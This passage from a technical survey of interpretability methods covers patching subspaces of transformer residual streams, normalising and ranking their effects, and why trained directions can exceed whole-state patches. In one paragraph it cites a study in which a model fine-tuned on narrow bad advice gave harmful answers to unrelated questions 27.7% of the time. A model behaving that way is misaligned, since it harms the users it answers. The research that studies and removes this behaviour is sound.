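The high raw effects of early layers are less surprising, because changing an early output alters the input to almost the whole model, much as replacing part of the prompt would. Researchers can rank by direct effect to find what writes the answer, or by raw effect to find what the answer depends on.

### What to freeze

The measured effect of a path depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Wang and colleagues recompute MLPs, so their method counts a subspace as directly linked to a head even if the head reads it only after an MLP has transformed it. If they froze the MLPs as well, the method would not count that link.

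*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, patched the output of attention layers and then restored later MLP outputs to their clean values. This removed 26.5% to 82.8% of the patch's effect, depending on the model and setting. Restoring later attention outputs removed less in all three models and sometimes increased the effect, by up to 34.6%. Restoring a component's output can increase the effect if that component was counteracting the patch.

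*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing between sender and receiver. Its scores therefore include routes through intermediate components, and the paper notes that these scores do not establish direct communication between two heads. They can help test whether a subspace's effect passes through a given head, but they cannot show that the head reads the subspace itself.

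Receivers can also affect one another. Name Mover 10.0 is one layer after 9.6 and 9.9, so changing their queries changes the state that 10.0 reads. Wang and colleagues' method excludes this influence by computing each receiver's new value with the other heads frozen. Adding $PP^\top\Delta$ to all three query inputs in one unfrozen run includes it, so the two methods can give different effects.

Freezing attention patterns has a more drastic consequence. A head's output at one position is

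$$W_O \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

where $v_s$ is the value at position $s$, $\alpha_s$ is the attention paid to it and $W_O$ maps the result back to the residual stream. If every $\alpha_s$ keeps its clean value, a patch can act only by changing what the heads copy. This setting would remove the position direction's whole effect through the Name Movers, because the signal works by moving their attention. An effect that disappears when attention is frozen therefore shows how the model uses the subspace, not that the model ignores it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the comparison for trained directions in particular, since these can raise attention to the patched position in ways that a whole-state patch does not.

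Blocking attention between two positions is a cruder alternative. The researcher sets the relevant attention scores to a large negative number, which reduces the attention weights to zero. But a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head attends more to the remaining positions. The output may change because of this added attention as well as the blocked attention.

### How many paths to test

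Testing every path is impossible in a full-sized model. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths through 12 layers, without counting moves between token positions.

Testing only the first reader on each path is feasible. A subspace after layer 8 has 112 possible readers: the query, key and value inputs of 36 heads, three MLPs and the final state. Ranking 12 subspaces over 500 prompt pairs takes 6,000 ordinary patched runs, but testing each reader separately takes 672,000. It makes sense to rank by raw effect first and trace paths only for the leading subspaces, plus a few with small raw effects, because a subspace's effects along different paths can cancel.

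Gradients can also narrow the search. The gradient $w$ used to estimate raw effects is a sum over readers:

$$w = \sum_r w_r, \qquad \text{effect through reader } r \approx w_r^\top PP^\top\Delta$$

Here $w_r$ is the gradient with respect to reader $r$'s own copy of the state. One backward pass can compute all 112 terms, which show any opposing routes that cancel in the total. As with raw effects, the estimates are least reliable for queries and keys.

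Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduced the cost for whole attention heads by discarding unpromising ones before path patching. Their method, accelerated path patching, uses two versions of a pruning algorithm that scores heads cheaply from their weights and activations. The standard version keeps heads that are active on the task in general. The contrastive version multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between clean and corrupted activations:

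$$S = |W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

A head that behaves the same way on both prompts gets a low contrastive score, even if the task depends on it. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep any head that either version selects, then run ordinary path patching on those heads.

They tested this on five tasks in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed 60 to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model. The resulting circuits were somewhat less accurate. When all heads outside the circuit took their corrupted values, they preserved an average of 70% of the original logit difference, compared with 76% for circuits from ordinary path patching.

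The loss was much greater in some cases. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the accelerated method found 86% of the heads in the ordinary circuit, and the preserved logit difference fell from 97% to 82%. In GPT-2 Large, it found only 48% of the heads in that model's ordinary circuit, and the preserved logit difference fell from 93% to 68%. Pruning had removed some of the missing heads before path patching could test them.

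A similar screen for subspaces could estimate how strongly each head could respond by computing the length of $W_Q PP^\top\Delta$, and the same for the head's key and value matrices. The researcher would then path-patch only the strongest candidates. To check the rest, the researcher can send $PP^\top\Delta$ to all of them in a single run. A large effect means the screen missed something important, but a small effect could also come from readers whose effects cancel.

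## Comparing raw effects between subspaces of different sizes

A raw effect measures how much the output changes when one subspace takes its corrupted value. This is enough for predicting the result of that patch, but less suitable for ranking subspaces by importance, because subspaces with more dimensions or more variance tend to have larger effects whatever they represent.

The influence of dimension follows from the first-order result of Tanyel and Ayvaz, by which the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole-state effect, written here as $E_{\text{whole}}$. Suppose a random rotation splits a $d$-dimensional stream into equal blocks of $k$ dimensions. There are $d/k$ blocks, and no block is more likely than another to receive a large share, so

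$$\text{average effect of a random subspace} \approx \frac{k}{d}\,E_{\text{whole}}$$

In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, patching a random 256-dimensional subspace should have about a third of the whole-state effect on average, and patching a random 32-dimensional subspace should have about a twenty-fourth.

Variance influences the raw effect through the difference vector $\Delta$, because a patch can move the state only as far as the two runs differ inside the subspace. If the clean and corrupted states were independent draws from the same set of prompts, the average squared length of $\Delta$ inside a subspace would be twice the subspace's variance, summed over its axes. Matched prompts are far from independent, so a subspace with more variance only tends to have a longer $\Delta$. The principal components that Huang and Hahn patched at the second "John" did not follow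 this tendency.

### Four adjustments

Suppose a researcher ranks three perpendicular subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream. The total effect $T$ is 3.2, and patching the whole state at the site has an effect of 2.4.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 32 | 64 | |
| Variance | 48 | 6 | 2 | |
| Raw effect | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 | A, B, C |
| Effect per dimension | 0.00375 | 0.015 | 0.005 | B, C, A |
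| Effect per unit of variance | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 | C, B, A |
| Fraction of $T$ | 30% | 15% | 10% | A, B, C |
| Multiple of the random average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | B, C, A |

The effect per dimension shows how much each direction contributes on average, which is useful when searching for the most compact set of directions behind a behaviour. It can also penalise a subspace for including useful directions. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches states from a model before reinforcement learning into the same model afterwards. Patching an eight-dimensional "think subspace" closed 75% of the gap between the two models, while patching only its first direction closed 22%. The single direction has the larger effect per dimension, at 22 percentage points compared with about 9, although the full subspace closes more than three times as much of the gap.

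Dividing a subspace's effect by its variance picks out subspaces that normally vary little but strongly influence the output, such as C. However, this score can rank subspaces differently in two models that compute the same thing, because the effect of a small patch grows with the distance the state moves, while variance grows with the square of that distance. Suppose we double every value a model writes along one direction and halve the weights that read from it. Ignoring normalisation layers, the model's output and the effect of patching that direction stay the same, but the variance quadruples, so the score falls to a quarter.

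The fraction of the total effect measures how much of the output difference between the two prompts is reproduced by patching the subspace. It makes effects easier to compare between tasks, but it doesn't correct for the size of the subspace.

Comparing a candidate with random subspaces shows whether it has more effect than an arbitrary subspace of the same dimension. Under the first-order formula, random subspaces with the dimensions of A, B and C have average effects of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The ratios in the table rank the candidates in the same order as effect per dimension, as they always do when the baseline is proportional to dimension. Subtracting the baseline instead gives 0.16, 0.38 and 0.12, so A moves above C. The difference is in units of the output, and unlike the ratio, it does not become huge when the baseline is close to zero.

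### Concentration in five tests

A ranking does not show whether the leading subspace is far ahead or barely ahead. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, a statistic better known from studies of income inequality. For $n$ subspaces with effects $e_1, \dots, e_n$, it is

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2n \sum_i e_i}$$

The pairwise differences between the raw effects of A, B and C are 0.48, 0.64 and 0.16. Each difference appears twice in the double sum, so the coefficient is $2.56 / (2 \times 3 \times 1.76) = 0.24$. The same coefficient is 0.32 for the effects per dimension and 0.36 for the effects per unit of variance.

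The coefficient is 0 when all effects are equal. If no effect is negative, its maximum is $(n-1)/n$, reached when one subspace has the entire effect. This maximum is 0.67 for three subspaces and 0.92 for thirteen. If some effects are negative, the coefficient can exceed it. For example, effects of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6 give 1.78, which cannot be interpreted as a degree of concentration.

Huang and Hahn used the coefficient to evaluate their NDM partitions. If a partition matches the model's own variables, changing one variable should produce an effect in one subspace and little elsewhere. They ran five tests on GPT-2 small, each averaged over 1,000 prompts:

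1. After layer 4, at the tokens that follow the first two names, they changed the information about which name came just before.
2. After layer 6, at the second mention of the repeated name, they changed the information about where that name first occurred.
3. After layer 8, at the last token, they changed the same position information.
4. After layer 8, at the last token, they changed the identity of the repeated name.
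5. After layer 9, at the last token of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they changed the starting year to 1701.

The corrupted prompts swap the first two names in tests 1 to 3 and swap the names throughout in test 4. The score is the drop in logit difference in the first four tests and the drop in the total probability of valid years in the fifth. According to earlier circuit studies, the model has finished writing the relevant information at these sites, and the heads that use it come later. Patching one layer too early could let another head overwrite the patched value, while patching one layer too late would miss some heads that had already read the clean value.

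The table gives the Gini coefficients. Every baseline uses NDM's subspace sizes. One version of PCA puts the directions with the most variance in the smallest subspaces, and the other puts them in the largest.

| Test and score | Original coordinates | Random rotation | PCA (smallest) | PCA (largest) | Feature clusters | NDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, raw | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
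| Test 1, per dimension | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Test 1, per unit of variance | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Test 2, raw | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Test 2, per dimension | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Test 2, per unit of variance | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Test 3, raw | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
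| Test 3, per dimension | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Test 3, per unit of variance | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Test 4, raw | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Test 4, per dimension | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Test 4, per unit of variance | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Test 5, raw | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
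| Test 5, per dimension | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Test 5, per unit of variance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The first two columns of numbers show how much inequality comes from size alone. In test 1, the original coordinates score 0.33 on raw effects but only 0.05 per dimension, and the sizes of the eleven subspaces themselves have a Gini coefficient of 0.28. Correcting for variance can also matter. PCA puts most of the variance in the largest subspaces, and its score in test 1 drops from 0.66 on raw effects to 0.39 per unit of variance.

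NDM has the highest average, 0.71 against 0.56 for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features. The clusters score higher on raw effects in test 3 (0.73 to 0.63) and test 4 (0.74 to 0.50). Per dimension, their scores fall to 0.39 and 0.31, which suggests that much of the raw effect came from using large subspaces. NDM scores highest per dimension in all five tests. Its weakest result is 0.38 per unit of variance in test 3, where the clusters and one version of PCA both do better.

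NDM would also have beaten the clusters with most other settings, since 22 of the 24 combinations scored above 0.56. Having more subspaces raises the maximum possible score but did not guarantee a higher score, as the combination that produced the finest partitions had the lowest average.

Huang and Hahn treat a coefficient above 0.6 as satisfactory. They chose this threshold by looking at a few distributions of effects, so it is a rule of thumb, not a statistical test. In their example for test 5, one 64-dimensional NDM subspace lowers the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect is 5.4 points, which gives a coefficient of 0.72. The same subspace also leads per dimension and per unit of variance, by factors of about 11 and 14. Second place depends on the score, since a 128-dimensional subspace is second by raw effect and per dimension, but a 64-dimensional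 one is second per unit of variance.

The coefficient does not show which subspace has the largest effect. Tests 3 and 4 change different information at the same site, so with a good partition, a different subspace should have the largest effect in each test. If one large subspace had the largest effect in both, the two coefficients could still be high even though the partition had failed to separate the two signals. The effects of individual subspaces therefore have to be reported alongside the coefficients.

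### Random subspaces of equal dimension

Dividing by dimension assumes that the effect of an arbitrary subspace grows in proportion to its size. Sharma and colleagues collected data that can test this in their bracket-closing transformer, which has a 64-dimensional stream. They removed subspaces that a probe had found to encode the distance between brackets, and random subspaces of the same dimension. The falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

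| Dimensions removed | Probe's subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 ± 16.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 ± 25.8 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 ± 26.2 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 ± 22.0 |

The damage from random subspaces rises with size, but much less than proportionally. A random subspace of two dimensions does about 10 points of damage per dimension, while one of 32 dimensions does only 2.3. Ranking subspaces by damage per dimension would therefore place small random subspaces far above large ones, although neither kind has any special content. Comparing each candidate with random subspaces of its own size avoids this problem. The probe's subspace did less damage than the random average at every size in the table.

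These ablations set the subspace to zero, so some of the damage from random subspaces may come from removing components that every prompt shares, which a patch would mostly preserve. The figures are also noisy. Sharma and colleagues recorded falls of 93.1 and 95.9 points when they removed all 64 dimensions, even though the two operations are identical in that case.

Patching two subspaces of equal dimension can change the state by different amounts. Eight random dimensions out of 5,120 contain, on average, 0.16% of a vector's squared length, so patching them may have no effect simply because it barely changes the state. A second control can address this by scaling a random change to the same length as the change made by patching the candidate subspace.

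Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used both kinds of control on a model with a 5,120-dimensional stream. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 27.7% of the time. Projecting out a "persona" subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of equal dimension made no difference. Adding the persona subspace's signal to the original model raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of equal length did not raise it. The second comparison is more demanding because the random change was as large as the persona change.

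One random subspace is not enough for either control. In the bracket experiment, the spread across random two-dimensional subspaces was almost as large as their average, so a single draw could have given a baseline far from that average. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used one random draw per layer, and this control closed −3% of the gap in one direction of patching and 10% in the other. If a candidate beats 19 random subspaces, another random subspace would have had a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. Lowering that chance to 1 in 100 takes 99 draws.

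### Small subspaces and large remainders

The first-order formula predicts that everything perpendicular to a small subspace will have nearly the whole effect, unless the small subspace is special. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, compared the two in Llama-3-8B. Their clean prompts gave twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new case to complete. The corrupted prompts shuffled the answers in the examples, so they no longer showed a consistent relation.

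To find the subspace, they calculated how the states at layer 30 varied together with the correct answers, and kept the directions that accounted for 98% of this shared variation. They then copied clean values into the corrupted run:

| Patch | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
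| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

A random subspace with 73 dimensions should restore about 1.7% of the gap, and one with 4,023 dimensions about 96%. The smaller subspace restored more than the larger one, so size cannot explain the difference. Another experiment copied values from a prompt about one relation into a prompt about another. Copying the values in the concept subspace changed the answer to fit the first prompt's relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal dimension and 3.3% for a subspace taken from an unrelated task. The subspace from the unrelated task is the stricter control, because the model presumably uses those directions for something.

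The 0% for the remainder does not prove that it is inactive, since accuracy can miss a change in the logits. Patching the two parts separately restored shares that add up to 78.8%, while patching them together restored 98.1%, so the remainder contributed something once the concept subspace had its clean value. Layer 30 is close to the output in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, so the compactness found there may not hold earlier in the model.

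*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. It divides each state into four perpendicular parts: the direction that directly raises the predicted token's score, two small subspaces that hold the highest-variance remaining directions in descending order, and a remainder with thousands of dimensions. Guda disturbed each part once, about an eighth of the way through ten instruction-tuned models, and measured the KL divergence of the output. Scrambling the remainder produced an average divergence of 2.8, which was 50 to 1,000 times the effect of disturbing either small subspace.

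Guda attributes this dominance to the number of dimensions in the remainder. Rotating the first small subspace, which has about four dimensions, gave a divergence of 0.052, or 0.013 per dimension. The streams in these models have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions, so the remainder's effect was about 0.0003 to 0.001 per dimension. The remainder is indispensable as a whole, even though an average direction in it matters little.

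The kind of disturbance mattered as much as the choice of subspace. Halving the remainder without changing its direction gave a divergence of 0.047, about a sixtieth of the effect of scrambling it. None of these interventions copies values from another prompt, so the figures measure sensitivity to damage and can't be used to identify which part carries a particular contrast.

A later experiment in the same paper compared subspaces closer in size. Guda rotated each one at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the model. Rotating the first small subspace (12 dimensions) changed the first generated token for 64.0% of prompts, compared with 28.2% for the second (16 dimensions) and 23.1% for the highest-variance directions of the remainder (33 to 51 dimensions). The smallest subspace had the largest immediate effect, which a bias towards larger subspaces would not produce.

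### Dividing by the gap between the runs

Many papers report the raw effect as a fraction of $T$. Within one prompt pair, every subspace's effect is divided by the same $T$, so the ranking doesn't change if $T$ is positive. Averaging the fractions over several pairs can change the ranking. Suppose $T$ is 7 on one pair, where subspaces X and Y have raw effects of 1.4 and 0.7. On a second pair, $T$ is 0.5 and the effects are 0.05 and 0.2. X has the higher average raw effect, 0.725 compared with 0.45. The fractions are 20% and 10% for X, and 10% and 40% for Y, so Y has the higher average fraction, 25% compared with 15%.

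Averaging fractions gives each pair equal weight, including pairs where the two prompts hardly differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead divide the average effect by the average $T$, which preserves the order of the average raw effects.

This second method also fails if the average gap is close to zero. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, by whether they came from a top quark or from lighter particles. They copied the clean output of one attention head at a time into a corrupted run and divided the resulting change in score by the clean score minus the corrupted score. Averaged over 2,000 jets, the clean score was 0.021 and the corrupted score was 0.089, a gap of −0.068.

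The resulting scores ran from +4.25 to −2.95, as if one head restored more than four times the difference between the runs. Multiplying the scores by that difference gives the underlying changes, about −0.29 and +0.20, which are modest in a model whose scores near the output average about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for the others. Because the difference was negative, it also reversed the order, so the head with the highest score lowered the output most. The difference was probably so small because the average included both kinds of jet, whose scores largely cancel.

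Changing the corruption can flip the sign of every score. When Rai and Ganguly corrupted the jets with Gaussian noise, the corrupted score became strongly negative and the gap would have been positive, so they could not combine those results with the others. A milder corruption that swapped whole jets kept the signs but reduced the scores, for example from +4.25 to +3.78. They attribute the reduction to a smaller gap. But the scores are divided by the gap, so a smaller gap alone would have raised them. The underlying changes must have shrunk proportionally more than the gap did.

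A simple safeguard is to report the raw effects and the gap next to any percentage. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

### Signed and absolute averages

Effects of opposite sign can cancel between prompts. Suppose a subspace pushes the model towards whichever name comes first in the sentence. Noising it lowers the logit difference when the first name is the right answer and raises it when the second is, so its average raw effect on a balanced set of prompts is near zero. To detect this subspace, the researcher has to take absolute values before averaging or separate the prompts by the order of the names. Taking the absolute value after averaging brings consistently harmful subspaces to the top of the list but still misses this one.

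Averaging absolute effects brings back the bias towards large subspaces. Incidental differences between prompts push the output slightly in either direction, and these effects no longer cancel when their absolute values are averaged. If a subspace's effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average absolute effect is about 0.4. Large subspaces contain more incidental differences, so their scores need a baseline from random subspaces scored in the same way.

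A signed ranking can place a useful head too low, as it did in the jet classifier. Rai and Ganguly added six attention heads to a circuit one at a time, from the highest signed score to the lowest, with every head outside the circuit switched off. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Head 3 of layer 1 came fifth, with a score of −2.48, but adding it raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain from any head except the first. Ranking by absolute score would have placed it third. That ranking would also have placed head 1 of layer 1 second, though that head added only 0.006 when it joined last. Each head's gain depends on which heads are already in the circuit, so the gains don't give a true order either.

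### How certain a rank is

An average effect comes from a limited sample of prompts, and its rank can change with another sample. A bootstrap estimates by how much:

1. Draw as many prompt pairs as the original set contains, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every subspace's score on this sample, including any normalisation.
3. Rank the subspaces again.
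4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and record the range of ranks that covers 95% of the repetitions for each subspace.

All subspaces must be compared on the same resampled pairs, because their effects tend to rise and fall together from pair to pair. Suppose two subspaces have average effects of 0.48 and 0.38 over 100 pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their effects have a correlation of 0.9. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.38 to 0.58 and 0.28 to 0.48. But the standard error of the difference is only 0.022, so the difference of 0.10 is more than four standard errors from zero and the ranking of the two is secure.

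Treating prompts that share a template or a question as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Nadaf therefore uses the prompt as the unit of analysis instead of the individual answer. For indirect-object sentences built from a few templates, the researcher can resample whole templates.

In a typical example, Rai and Ganguly measured how strongly one head's output affected another's for eleven pairs of heads, and bootstrapped the effects with 500 resamples. The effects fell into three groups, from 1.19 to 1.45, from 0.85 to 0.90 and from 0.68 to 0.75, and intervals from different groups did not overlap. Three effects in the middle group, 0.850, 0.855 and 0.858, had almost identical intervals. The data therefore support ranking the three groups, but not all eleven pairs.

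A bootstrap over prompts keeps the model fixed. Rai and Ganguly trained their classifier five times from different random starting points and ranked the heads by the damage from switching each one off. The top two heads had mean damage of 1.491 and 1.469, with standard deviations of about 0.05 across runs. The same six heads ranked highest in every run, but their order varied.

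## When a subspace scores higher than the whole state

Many published subspaces have a larger patching effect than the whole state at the same site, even though a whole-state patch copies everything the subspace patch copies and the rest of the state as well.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 tasks, nearly all about English grammar. In one task, the clean prompt "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the corrupted prompt "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the raw effect on the logit difference, taken at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. In Pythia-14m, the smallest model, directions trained with DAS scored 3.94 on average and the whole-state patch scored 1.40. In one task that required choosing between "ever" and "never", the model was right 38% of the time, below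 the 50% expected from guessing. On that task, the whole-state patch scored 0.10 and DAS scored 5.50.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. Patching it had 109.8% of the effect of swapping the whole prompt. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that changed the model's answer as intended in 94% of cases, compared with 7% when the entire state was patched at the same site.

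Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether such an excess comes from the network or from the method that chose the direction. Their base and source inputs are the clean and corrupted prompts of a noising patch, and their effects have the same sign as the raw effect.

### How a part can exceed the whole

The gradient estimate of a subspace's effect, $w^\top PP^\top\Delta$, shows how this is possible. If the columns of $Q$ span everything perpendicular to $P$, the estimates for the two parts add up to the estimate for the whole state:

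$$w^\top PP^\top\Delta + w^\top QQ^\top\Delta = w^\top\Delta$$

To first order, a subspace therefore exceeds the whole exactly when patching everything else at the site has a negative effect.

A subspace can score higher than the whole state when another subspace has an opposing effect. Suppose a partition has three subspaces with effects of 2.6, 0.2 and −0.8, which add up to the whole-state patch's effect of 2.0. If the third subspace carries a signal that works against the other two, then 2.6 is a fair measure of the first.

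But a search over directions can produce a negative remainder even if the model has no opposing signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state that has two coordinates. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while the output depends equally on both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Patching a unit direction $d$ moves the state by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$ and has the effect $(d^\top w)(d^\top\Delta)$:

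| Patched direction | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Along $\Delta$: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$: (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Along $w$: (0.71, 0.71) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction: (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The whole-state patch moves the state by (1, 0) and has an effect of 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it moves the state 0.35 along the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the state the same distance the opposite way along that coordinate. If the first coordinate holds the variable of interest, the direction with the largest effect matches that variable less well than the direction with an effect of exactly 1.

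### The largest effect a direction can have

Tanyel and Ayvaz extend this to many prompt pairs with a matrix, written here in bold to distinguish it from the output measure $M$:

$$\mathbf{M} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right]$$

The average runs over prompt pairs, and each gradient $w$ comes from the midpoint between the clean and corrupted states. To first order, patching a direction $d$ has the average effect $d^\top\mathbf{M}d$. Two properties of $\mathbf{M}$ then answer the question:

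- Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average effect of the whole-state patch.
- Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the largest average effect that any single direction can have.

The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the best direction exceeds the whole state exactly when the remaining eigenvalues add up to a negative number. In the example,

$$\mathbf{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

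which has a trace of 1 and eigenvalues of 1.207 and −0.207. For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the largest possible effect is the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

When the output depends on the same direction of the state for every pair, the excess depends on a single angle $\theta$, the angle between that direction and the average change in the state:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

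The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and about 3.4 at 80. Large angles are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, on tasks with only two possible answers. Most of the difference between the two prompts at that point does not directly affect the choice between the answers.

The best single direction does not always score higher than the whole state. Suppose one pair has $w$ and $\Delta$ both equal to (1, 0) and another has both equal to (0, 1). The whole-state patch has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction averages more than 0.5, because a direction with a larger effect on one pair has a smaller effect on the other.

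### Why training finds these directions

The cross-entropy loss in DAS keeps falling as the patch's effect grows. Suppose the model gives the corrupted prompt's answer a probability of 60% on that prompt. A patch that exactly reproduces the corrupted output has a loss of 0.51. Another direction might raise the probability to 95%, which cuts the loss to 0.05, so training favours that direction. Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction by maximising the logit difference, which, unlike the probability, has no upper limit.

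A squared-error loss with target $T$ penalises this overshoot. A difference of means has no built-in tendency to overshoot, and in the two-coordinate example it would give the direction of $\Delta$, with an effect of 1.

### Testing the losses at the last state

To tell an excess from a real effect, a researcher needs to know what the network produces without any training. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the whole-state patch for this and distinguish two kinds of site. At a complete cut, the difference between the prompts can reach the output only through the patched states, so the whole-state effect is exactly $T$. The two sites that serve as checks on patching code are complete cuts: all positions of one layer, and the last layer's state at the last position, which they call the readout. At a partial cut, such as a single position in an earlier layer, the researcher has to measure the whole-state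 effect.

They began at the readout, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, factual recall and indirect objects. They kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough test pairs and a total effect clearly above zero. For each combination, they trained single directions with several losses, starting from the same three random directions each time, and scored the trained directions on test pairs.

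With a cross-entropy loss, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model, and the effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. With a squared-error loss that targeted each pair's total effect, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. The model, prompts and starting directions were the same for both losses, so the loss must account for the difference.

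Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested other explanations, including the choice of nouns in the prompts. Some of the agreement prompts changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun pushed the output the opposite way from changing the number, it could lower the whole-state effect and make the effect of a pure number direction look too large by comparison. When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, the medians were 1.20 to 2.14 times $T$, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

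The excess persisted on new prompts that resembled the old ones, but often disappeared on less similar prompts. On indirect-object sentences with two possible names, cross-entropy directions still exceeded $T$ on unseen templates in all 13 models tested. Sentiment directions trained on movie reviews, however, had a median effect of 0.83 times $T$ on other templates. In most cases where the excess disappeared, even the strongest direction found on the training pairs no longer clearly exceeded $T$.

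Using larger subspaces did not solve this problem, since DAS subspaces with up to 64 dimensions nearly always exceeded $T$ when single directions did. With twenty possible names in the indirect-object task, one direction had a median effect of 0.15 to 0.23 times $T$, because different pairs of names need different directions. With 16 dimensions, the effect rose to between 1.13 and 1.60 times $T$, so testing only single directions on this task would have missed the excess.

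### Excess effects inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz then mapped six models with up to a billion parameters on 78 tasks. They trained directions at the last token of each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the verb, in every second layer. Changing the prompt could affect 18,221 of these sites. At 16,489 of them, about 90%, a cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state, by a median of $0.14T$.

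Patching the whole state at one position might understate what the site contributes, for instance if its content matters only in combination with another position. They therefore also measured the effect that patching the site adds when one other region in the same layer is patched too, and used whichever setting gave the larger effect on the training pairs. They call this the whole-state effect in its best context. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than this at 15,998 sites.

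Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with every later attention pattern frozen at its clean value. This removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect.

The reason is similar to that in the two-coordinate example. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the state at the patched position. To first order, a whole-state patch changes the score by $a^\top\Delta$. If $a$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, this change is zero, but patching only the direction halfway between them raises the score by half the product of their lengths. The softmax that turns scores into weights can then amplify the rise. For example, a token that receives 1% of a head's attention receives about half of it once its score rises by 4.6. This calculation covers only the first layer that reads the site, and the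 largest rise in attention often came in a later layer.

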